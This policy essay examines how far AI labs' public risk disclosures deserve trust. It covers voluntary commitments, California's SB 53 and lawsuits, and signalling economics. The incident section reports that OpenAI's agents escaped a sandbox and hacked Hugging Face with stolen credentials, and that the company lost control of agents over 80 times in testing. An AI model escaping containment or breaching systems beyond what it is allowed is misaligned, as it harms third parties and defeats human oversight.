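# AI labs' disclosure of risks: whether it earns credibility, and how voluntary transparency differs from enforceable rules

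## What do AI labs disclose, and what obliges them to?

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish a good deal about the dangers of their technology. Much of it concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or very large damage if someone misuses a model or humans lose control of it. Labs warn about this risk in public, publish policies for managing it, report test results when they release a model, and sometimes later describe what went wrong.

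Most of the labs' disclosure began as voluntary. The European Union and California have since made parts of it a legal requirement, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI, partly over safety assurances it had given the public. How much weight a disclosure deserves therefore depends on what kind it is and what happens to the lab if it proves false or the lab goes back on it.

### Four kinds of disclosure

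A risk warning is a public statement that the technology could cause grave harm, without a commitment to do anything specific about it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic warned in the registration statement for its share offering that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be so large that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite it. The passage appears in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit in which four civil-society groups quote the labs' own warnings against them.

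A safety framework is a lab's published policy on how it will assess severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, which covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI requires security controls and safeguards at the "High" threshold, and is to halt further development at "Critical" until it meets a stricter standard. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Unlike safety managers in aviation or nuclear power, the labs seldom put a number on the risk they would accept.

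A system card, which some labs call a model card, accompanies a particular model and reports on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. Labs sometimes report unfavorable results. According to Bengio and colleagues, several labs released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

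AI labs sometimes disclose incidents after they happen. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped an isolated test environment (a "sandbox") and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), which also reports the company's pledges to invest in stronger safeguards. An incident report of this kind is easier to check than a warning about future risks because another party was involved. By OpenAI's own account, Hugging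 Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did.

### From the White House to the courts

AI labs made their first formal promises on 21 July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted a list of commitments at the White House, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Eight more, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that year, but on 29 September 2025 he signed another, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of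 Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI. The Hugging Face attack followed in July, and a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. California sued OpenAI four days later.

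### Degrees of obligation

Two documents that look alike on a lab's website can bind the lab to very different degrees. The table below runs from the weakest obligation to the strongest, with legal examples from California.

| Degree | Who can change it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The lab, at any time | Nobody in particular | The lab has promised nothing, so at most embarrassment |
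| Voluntary commitment | The lab | Journalists, researchers and campaigners, mostly from public information | Criticism |
| Public claim that deception law can reach | The lab can drop it for the future but cannot unsay it | A public authority or a private plaintiff, and then a court | Court orders and civil penalties, if the claim misled people |
| Disclosure duty | The legislature | The state | A civil penalty |
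| Duty to follow one's own framework | The legislature can change the duty; the lab can change the framework | The state | A civil penalty |
| Substantive safety rule | The legislature or a regulator | A regulator or a court | Penalties or a ban, whatever the lab has told the public |

Anthropic's warning about insurers contains no promise, but it is subject to stricter legal limits than the same words in an interview would be, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors in a registration statement. More generally, California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

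A company that makes a voluntary commitment also decides how long to keep it. The White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the promises companies made that July, which include testing by outsiders and a public report on every significant new model. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the text provides for no inspector or penalty. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lets signatories change their approach if they publicly explain why. They had good reason to keep that right, because the science of testing AI models is young and a rule fixed in 2024 might well have required the wrong tests by 2026.

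Because of that flexibility, outsiders can rarely tell whether a lab has kept its word. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether labs comply with their own frameworks, in part because the frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised audit exists. When somebody notices a lapse, the usual consequence is press coverage. Four major developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that an arrangement that depends on who runs a company is not a safety regime. She makes the same criticism of government testing in the United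 States, since the federal centre that evaluates models also works through voluntary agreements with the labs.

But a voluntary promise can have legal consequences that the company making it did not plan. Consumer-protection law against misleading statements by businesses also applies to AI companies. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, pointed out in 2023 that a company that broke its White House commitments could face action from the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices deceptive business practices.

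California has now tried the same idea under its Unfair Competition Law. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure sandboxes, while failing to follow its internal policies. He is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), and he wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. No court has yet tested the allegations.

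Deception law applies when a company's conduct does not match its words, so a prosecutor has little basis for a deception case against a lab that gives no assurances, however careless the lab is. This may be one reason Bonta also pleads public nuisance, the legal wrong of endangering the public, which does not depend on what OpenAI told anyone.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) now requires large developers to publish information about each new model and to report critical safety incidents, as the statute defines them, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The legislature's stated reason was that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation.

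The same penalty applies to a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The state enforces a text that the lab writes and may rewrite, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California can therefore penalise one lab under this provision for conduct that a rival's laxer framework allows. A lab could leave a voluntary framework on its website and ignore it, but now a lab that wants to abandon a safeguard has to amend the document openly or risk a lawsuit.

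A substantive safety rule requires a lab to meet a standard set by someone else, or to refrain from some act. Hatheway gives the example of medicines: a pharmaceutical company must run clinical trials under a Food and Drug Administration framework rather than judge its own risks. California nearly adopted a rule of this type in 2024 with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The bill would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). After the veto, Newsom set up a working group to study the matter, and SB 53 followed the next year. The lawsuit against OpenAI might produce a similar rule for one company, since Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to use secure testing environments and monitoring systems. If he wins that order, a judge will have created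 a binding safety rule, while the state's legislature has so far enacted mainly rules about disclosure and frameworks that labs write themselves.

### Honesty, competence and safety

A lab's critics and admirers often fail to address each other's points because they are answering different questions. One may be asking whether the lab is honest about risk, another whether it manages risk competently, and a third whether its products are safe to use. The Hugging Face case illustrates the differences between these questions fairly well, though much of the detail comes from a plaintiff.

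The California Attorney General says OpenAI has been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He does not call those warnings false, and uses them to argue that the company knew what it was handling. But he does call OpenAI's assurances about its own precautions misleading. The Irreplaceable Education Fund makes a similar argument against all five labs, and writes of their predictions of catastrophe that the "Defendants are not wrong". So a lab that is candid about the technology can still be misleading about itself.

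OpenAI might also have believed all its assurances and still built a sandbox that leaked, which would be a failure of competence, not honesty. The agents did get out, and the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of this in the weeks before the attack. He also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number reflects badly on the company's controls, but comparisons with other labs need care, because a lab that watched its agents less closely would have found fewer cases and looked better.

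Whether the products are safe is a separate question. The agents ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, and in California's account OpenAI leaves out or removes, during such experiments, the protections that it builds into the models it releases. A customer could therefore have had a safe chatbot while the company's tests endangered strangers. Even the best sandbox for those tests would not make the chatbot safer. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT itself, the Associated Press reports, claiming that it gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia.

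Outsiders can test a lab's models much more easily than they can judge its honesty. Anyone with access to a released model can test it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, although Hatheway notes that it receives computing credits from labs it works with. To judge a lab's honesty, an investigator has to compare what the lab told the public with what it knew at the time, and the lab holds most of that evidence. Even subpoenas may not obtain it. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI has answered his with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

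## When should admitting a risk make a company more believable?

Outsiders cannot see inside a lab, so they have to judge it by what it says and does in public. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants and sellers. Their work implies that an admission should make a company more believable only if a less trustworthy company would have been less likely to make it, and that how alarming the admission sounds matters much less.

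### What cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that listeners cannot check and that does not directly help or harm the speaker. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such statements can still carry some information. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender divides the possible truths into ranges and reveals only which range the truth lies in.

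An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the danger of a lab's model is equally likely to be any level from 0 to 1. A regulator wants to set precautions at exactly that level, and the lab wants them 0.1 lower. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the precautions and the level it prefers. If the regulator took the lab's figure at face value, the lab would understate the danger. The regulator knows this, so an exact figure is not credible.

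The regulator can believe a rougher message, in which the lab reports only whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The regulator then sets precautions at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.85 for "above" and 0.35 for "below". A lab whose model has a danger of 0.5 wants precautions of 0.4, so it prefers the 0.35 it gets by telling the truth to the 0.85 it would get by lying. The boundary is 0.7 because a lab whose model has that danger wants precautions of 0.6, which is equally far from 0.35 and 0.85. If the lab wanted precautions 0.25 or more below the true danger, no message would be credible.

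An admission of high danger can be believable even if nobody can check it, provided it leads to precautions that a lab with a safer model would not want. Whether it is believable depends on how far the interests of the lab and its audience overlap. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender who wants exactly what the receiver wants can reveal everything, while talk between parties with directly opposed interests is uninformative. If a lab profits when the public thinks its models are powerful enough to be dangerous, it may admit to danger whether or not the danger is real.

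### What a costly signal adds

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied how people can show what they are like by spending money and effort. Before hiring applicants, an employer can observe their education but not their productivity. In Spence's example, each applicant in one group produces 1 and each applicant in the other produces 2. Getting y units of education costs a less productive applicant y, counting both money and effort, and a more productive applicant half as much.

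Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education, y\*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that level costs a less productive applicant y\*, so they will not study if 1 is more than 2 − y\*. It costs a more productive applicant half as much, so they will study if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold whenever y\* is between 1 and 2. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

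To be informative, a signal must cost the better type less; a high cost alone is not enough. Spence points out that if a signal costs everyone the same, everyone will invest in it to the same degree and employers will learn nothing.

The same reasoning applies to labs. A careful lab here is one that manages its risks well, and a careless lab is one that does not. If a careful lab would lose less by sending a signal than it would gain from being believed, and a careless lab would lose more than it would gain, only the careful lab will send it.

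Suppose, again with invented numbers, that being believed is worth 5 to any lab because it brings customers, recruits and lighter scrutiny. An outside audit costs a careful lab 2, mostly in staff time, and a careless lab 9, because the auditors will find faults that it must fix or explain. The careful lab gains 3 by accepting the audit, while the careless lab would lose 4 and so refuses. A public warning about catastrophic risk costs either lab only 0.1, so both issue one for a chance at 5, and the public then cannot tell them apart.

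The audit stops working as a signal if these numbers change enough. If a lab is about to sell shares and being believed is worth 10, even the careless lab gains by accepting the audit. If the lab can choose a lenient auditor, the careless lab's cost might fall from 9 to 3, and it will accept the audit even when being believed is worth only 5. If a reputation for care brings so little reward that being believed is worth only 1, neither lab will accept an audit. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) makes the related complaint that proposals for companies to make their technology more beneficial to society tend to ignore whether companies have any incentive to follow them.

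Spence's job applicants, unlike AI labs, enter the market too rarely to have a reason to build a reputation for telling the truth, so the cost of education makes their claims credible instead. AI labs publish something about safety every few weeks. A lab that expects to need the public's trust next year has some reason not to mislead it today, because a false statement can damage that trust even if it took little effort to make.

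But reputation works only if people eventually find out who was right. In Spence's model, employers learn how productive workers are after hiring them and correct any mistaken beliefs. The public cannot easily do the same with catastrophic risk, because a careless lab might go for years without a catastrophe, and during that time its record on catastrophes would look the same as a careful lab's.

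### How far to change one's mind

In reality, some careless labs will accept an audit, perhaps because they overrate themselves, and some careful labs will refuse one to protect trade secrets. To judge from an action whether a lab is careful, an observer therefore needs to know how much more often careful labs take that action than careless ones do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, then gives how much the observer should raise or lower the probability that the lab is careful.

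Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.4 that a lab is careful, and suppose that 90% of careful labs and 75% of careless ones issue warnings. The probability that a lab is careful and issues a warning is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the probability that it is careless and issues one is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. A warning therefore raises the observer's probability that the lab is careful only slightly, from 0.4 to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.45), or about 0.44.

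If 80% of careful labs and 20% of careless labs accept audits, the same calculation gives 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.73. The table also shows what the observer should conclude about labs that do neither. All the percentages are invented.

| What the lab does | Share of careful labs | Share of careless labs | Probability that the lab is careful (0.40 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a warning | 90% | 75% | 0.44 |
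| Issues no warning | 10% | 25% | 0.21 |
| Accepts an audit | 80% | 20% | 0.73 |
| Refuses an audit | 20% | 80% | 0.14 |

How strongly an act suggests that a lab is careful depends on the ratio between the share of careful labs that do it and the share of careless labs that do. A careful lab is 1.2 times as likely as a careless one to issue a warning and four times as likely to accept an audit. If the two acts are otherwise unrelated, a lab that does both has a 0.76 probability of being careful, so a warning adds very little once we know the lab has accepted an audit.

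When nearly every lab issues warnings, a lab that issues none stands out. In the example, a missing warning lowers the observer's estimate by 0.19, while a warning raises it by 0.04. Critics can reasonably give warnings little weight as evidence of care and still worry about a lab that never issues any.

### Why silence does not always give a lab away

Outsiders can sometimes treat a company's silence as a sign of bad news. In separate papers published in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out when this inference is sound for companies that can withhold information but cannot lie about it. They found that under the right conditions, every company discloses what it knows, even if no law requires it. Economists call this the unraveling result.

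Suppose each lab has a safety score from 1 to 5, with 5 the best and every score equally common. A lab can publish its true score or stay silent, and it wants the public to think its score is as high as possible. If all labs stayed silent, the public would assume the average, 3, so labs with a 4 or 5 would do better by publishing. Once they have published, the public knows that the silent labs have a 3 or lower and assumes an average of 2, so labs with a 3 publish as well. The average of the remaining scores is then 1.5, which gives labs with a 2 a reason to publish. Only labs with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing, and the public can infer their score from their silence.

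This argument depends on several assumptions that often don't hold for AI labs. If they did, disclosure laws would be almost unnecessary.

The public must be able to rely on what labs publish. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from Grossman's and Milgrom's models, in which companies cannot lie, to cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty. AI labs are somewhere in between, since deception law can penalize a false statement but cannot prevent it. A statement's place on the continuum also depends on its content. Outsiders can rerun a published test on a released model, but they cannot check a lab's claim that it would halt development at some future danger level. A careless lab can make that claim as easily as a careful one, so outsiders learn little from whether a lab makes it.

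Publishing a score may also harm a lab. If the harm is equivalent to losing 1.2 points, a lab with a 2 would be left with 0.8, so it would do better to stay silent even if the public assumed the worst and gave it a 1. AI labs have legitimate reasons to withhold some results, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could itself help someone build one. But careless labs can give the same reason, and outsiders will find it hard to tell them from careful ones.

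The public must also know that the lab has the information. Ronald Dye argued in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that when investors are unsure whether a company's managers know anything worth disclosing, managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for managers with no news.

Suppose that only half of the labs have run the safety test, that the other half would score 3 on average, and that a lab which has not run the test cannot prove it. The public now can't tell untested labs from those hiding a low score, so it expects every silent lab to score about 2.6. Labs that scored 1 or 2 look better if they stay silent, while labs that scored 3 or more still publish. A lab that fears a bad result also has a reason not to run the test, or to run it and tell nobody. Dye's argument therefore supports requiring labs to say which tests they have run, even when the details of the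 results have to stay confidential.

Finally, the audience has to be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a game played for cash. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when the guesses were high. This is nearly the same as the safety-score game above, and the theory predicts that receivers should take silence to mean a 1.

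In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the numbers they did not see. The players were also asked what they expected the other side to do. Senders who expected receivers to be more trusting withheld more, and on average they were right about the receivers. So the senders who stayed silent were mostly exploiting the receivers' lack of scepticism.

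The receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback about how they had done. A laboratory game played for cash differs greatly from AI regulation, and a regulator or professional investor is probably harder to fool than a volunteer. But the public gets very little feedback about undisclosed AI risks, since it seldom learns what a lab chose to leave out. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers understand what a company's silence means. For AI labs, that might be as simple as a public list of standard tests with a blank beside each one a lab has not reported.

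### Two attempts to apply the theory to AI

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The paper defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it backs down. It draws on research about international conflict and is mainly about how governments and companies can avoid misreading each other.

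The report describes four ways to incur such a cost. A lab ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models. It incurs sunk costs when it spends at the outset, for example by investing heavily in testing facilities. Installment costs come due over time, like the burden of sustained outside verification. Reducible costs are incurred up front, but the lab can recover them later through its own actions. CSET's examples include investing in models that are easier for humans to interpret.

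CSET's definition differs from Spence's condition because a penalty for backing down does not by itself separate careful labs from careless ones. The penalty does separate them if careless labs are more likely to break their promises and outsiders notice when they do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab loses 10 when a breach is exposed, and that careful labs break a given promise 10% of the time and careless labs 80%. If every breach comes to light, the expected loss from making the promise is 1 for a careful lab and 8 for a careless one. If being believed is worth 5, only the careful lab will make the promise. But if outsiders notice only half of the breaches, the careless lab's expected loss falls to 4, so it will make the promise too. The second case seems closer to the labs' actual situation, because few outside assessments of compliance with safety frameworks exist.

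*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) introduced installment and reducible costs to the study of international relations and tested them experimentally alongside the two older types. All four could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. This gives an AI lab little reason to expect that people will believe a low-cost public commitment.

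CSET also compared two signals from AI labs. It judged that researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks received OpenAI's system card for the model well, but that the card did less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier, and competitors rushed to catch up. Google, for instance, created a fast track through its internal reviews. In CSET's view, the release and the rush that followed overshadowed the careful work in the card.

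Its favourable example was Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. CSET classed the lost revenue as an installment cost and took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". The Decoder quotes this passage in *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board when it praised this competitor, and according to The Decoder the report led to a confrontation between her and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

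CSET's case for Anthropic is plausible but incomplete. Outsiders could see that Claude was not on sale, but they had to rely largely on Anthropic for the reason. A lab whose chatbot was not ready would also have delayed it, and would have lost much less revenue by doing so. The delay is strong evidence of care only if observers have independent grounds to think that Anthropic could have released a competitive product earlier. The same test applies to later cases, such as OpenAI's decision to slow the release of its Astra model, which Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

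In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to let outsiders check what developers claim, rather than ways to raise the penalty for false promises. They sorted these into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. The institutional mechanisms they proposed include third-party audits to replace companies' self-assessments, exercises in which testers try to make a system misbehave, rewards for people who find safety problems, and the sharing of incidents. Software mechanisms provide evidence about a particular AI system's properties, and hardware mechanisms can help substantiate claims about how an organisation uses its computing power.

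These proposals move claims away from cheap talk and towards the conditions in Grossman and Milgrom's models, where companies can stay silent but cannot lie. They would also help labs to trust each other. One question in OpenAI's summary of the paper is how a developer can verify that its competitors will follow best practices instead of cutting corners. Brundage later made the same point about both companies and countries in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, arguing that they have less reason to cut corners to keep up if they know their rivals are taking precautions.

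But somebody has to set up and pay for the checking. In 2020, the recommendation on audits was to create a task force to research how to conduct and fund them. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns of tensions between transparency, privacy and security, so more checking is not always better. Giving an auditor full access to a dangerous model adds another party from whom someone could steal it.

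### What should move an observer

A general warning that AI could kill millions of people should add very little to a lab's credibility. A careless lab can issue it as easily as a careful one, nobody can check it soon, and it applies equally to the lab's competitors. A report of how often the lab's own model helped novices with a dangerous task should add more, provided the lab gives outsiders the means to repeat the test. A lab that had never run the test would struggle to produce such a report, and one that had falsified the result would risk exposure. Specific admissions about a lab's own conduct also deserve more weight than general warnings, for the same reasons.

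The length and polish of a safety report deserve less weight than they used to. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and start-ups, points out that generative AI makes it much easier to produce the signals evaluators use to judge people's expertise. Labs can probably now draft long safety reports with far less expert labour, too.

Admitting a risk should also make a company more believable when the facts were unlikely to come out anyway. OpenAI could not have counted on keeping the Hugging Face attack quiet, because the victim already knew about it. Outsiders had much less chance of discovering how often OpenAI lost control of its agents in internal tests. If OpenAI volunteered that figure, the admission is better evidence of candour than its announcement of the attack. It should make people trust OpenAI's reports about itself more, but it should also make them doubt that its controls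 work, so OpenAI should not be rewarded for such honesty with looser supervision.

A lab can do most for its credibility before it knows its test results. If it announces which tests it will run, who will run them and when the findings will appear, but then publishes nothing, the public will know that the lab has information and can draw the right conclusion, rather than assume it never ran the tests. The commitment is more credible still if outside testers have the right to publish without the lab's permission, because the lab has to grant that right before it knows whether the results will be embarrassing.

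## Why do labs warn about their own products, and who believes them?

Companies rarely tell the public that their product could cause a catastrophe. Observers have offered three explanations for why AI labs do it. The labs may mean what they say. They may be advertising, since calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Or they may want rules that would burden their rivals more than themselves.

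One executive can have all three motives at once, so looking for the single "real" one is probably a mistake. But different motives would sometimes lead a lab to take different actions, especially when a legislature proposes to regulate it.

### The case for sincerity

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued at length that the warnings are sincere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that building AI too fast is reckless, but that refusing to build it would forgo great benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states. He co-founded Anthropic to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed. He says the company has kept informing the public about the risks even when critics accused it of hype or of "regulatory capture", which means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

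In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei explained how warnings fit into this plan. He thinks the size of the danger depends mostly on how developers behave, and that one careful lab can improve the others. It can publish safety methods for them to copy, share its risk analyses so that the public oversees the industry better, and attract staff by acting responsibly. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He says those companies almost always take more interest in those practices afterward.

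The dates partly support him. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, long before Anthropic existed or had anything to sell. Some of those who warn most loudly also have little to gain by it. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher publicly quit because he feared AI might wipe out humanity, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, then put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Saanya Ojha rejects the charge that Amodei is stoking fear to protect his market position. She sees him as someone who feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming.

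If labs are sincere, they should warn about risks even when doing so loses them customers, and support rules that bind themselves. But a sincere belief can also serve a lab's interests. Amodei's conclusion that responsible people should build the most advanced AI is also a reason for Anthropic to exist.

### The case that warnings are marketing

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts but presents them as dangers. He was mainly criticizing academics and journalists. For example, a critic who warns that an app can control people's minds accepts the company's claim that the app works.

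Later versions of the idea put more blame on the companies. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* describes how the writer Cory Doctorow mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg pitches to Meta's investors, meaning the overblown claim that Meta's technology is uncannily good at making people buy things. Vice applied criti-hype to AI in a podcast with Vinsel, which it introduced by remarking that people say these technologies could ruin us all when they are selling something. Vice was accusing sellers of spreading fear on purpose, which is a stronger accusation than Vinsel's original one.

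Some of the labs' language fits the suspicion that their warnings are partly marketing. Quartz counted twelve uses of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in Amodei's long January 2026 essay on AI risk, and took the essay to be partly "a positioning statement". The phrase describes a threat, but it could equally be used to sell the product. The timing of a later essay, in September, adds to the suspicion, because Anthropic had by then confidentially filed a draft of its share-offering documents, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports, without endorsing the view, that some read the September essay as a marketing ploy ahead of the offering.

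A lab that was only advertising would talk about dangers that make its models look impressive and keep quiet about those that make its staff look careless. It would also have no reason to support binding rules. The July attack on Hugging Face is hard to classify by this test because it made OpenAI's agents look formidable and the company's precautions look poor.

Fear is also a strange way to sell AI to the general public. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic need more users, more business and government customers, and permits for data centres, and that public distrust tends to lead to demands for tougher regulation. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, public opposition led Germany to shut down all its nuclear plants. The marketing explanation is therefore more plausible if the warnings are aimed at investors, who may take danger as a sign of value and will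 not be voting on local data centres.

Critics often add that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, with survey experiments on about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made respondents more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. The critics' claim therefore looks weak, at least for readers of headlines. The experiments did not study legislators, who have limited time and could still be distracted.

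### The case that labs want to burden their rivals

The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download, run or modify it. Many of the best are Chinese, and they cost customers much less than the leading American models. A Mozilla report in September put the best open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning US policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, despite their fierce rivalry.

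Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that this was "very suspicious timing" for American labs to call for slower progress. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". But both also think the labs' worries are real. Von Thun called many of their views on safety "very genuinely held", and Loke said the labs had some safety concerns and some commercial anxiety.

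Motives are especially hard to judge in the case of open-weight models because people could support the same rule for safety or for commercial reasons. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Catherine Flick, a professor at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that the potential harm from doing so outweighs the benefits its defenders claim. A law requiring safeguards that users cannot remove would burden open-weight developers most, whether the people who wrote it cared about bioweapons or market share.

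Observers can also learn little about a lab's motives from its support for limits on selling advanced chips to China. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to those chips was the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap in AI (Chhabra, 2025). Amodei has denied that such controls are a way to "duck the competition", writing that American companies must still build better models than Chinese ones. That may be true, but a company that lobbies to deprive its rivals of chips would say the same thing.

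In a milder version of the capture argument, labs want regulation as long as they get to design it. Michael Hiltzik makes this case in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*. He compares the labs to Sam Bankman-Fried, the former cryptocurrency tycoon, who asked Congress in 2022 to give his industry an underfunded regulator instead of an aggressive one. OpenAI's policy blueprint of June 2026 would make the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation the main US overseer of AI. Hiltzik doubts the center's independence because virtually every AI company belongs to a consortium run by its parent agency. A lab with this motive would support weak national rules and oppose stronger state ones.

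### How labs have lobbied

Labs have had several opportunities to support or resist legislation, starting with SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, and its successor, SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, which became law in 2025, is mainly about disclosure, like SB 53. Federal preemption would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, whether or not Congress replaced them. A dash in the table means the lab's record is thin or unclear.

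| Lab | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Federal preemption | Political spending on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it | Criticised its breadth, later welcomed the signed law | Opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 and still opposes broad preemption | $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards |
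| OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed, then asked for a stronger law in August 2026 | Welcomed the signed law | Asked the White House for it in 2025 | Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a group that opposes state-by-state rules |
| Google | Opposed | — | — | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban | — |
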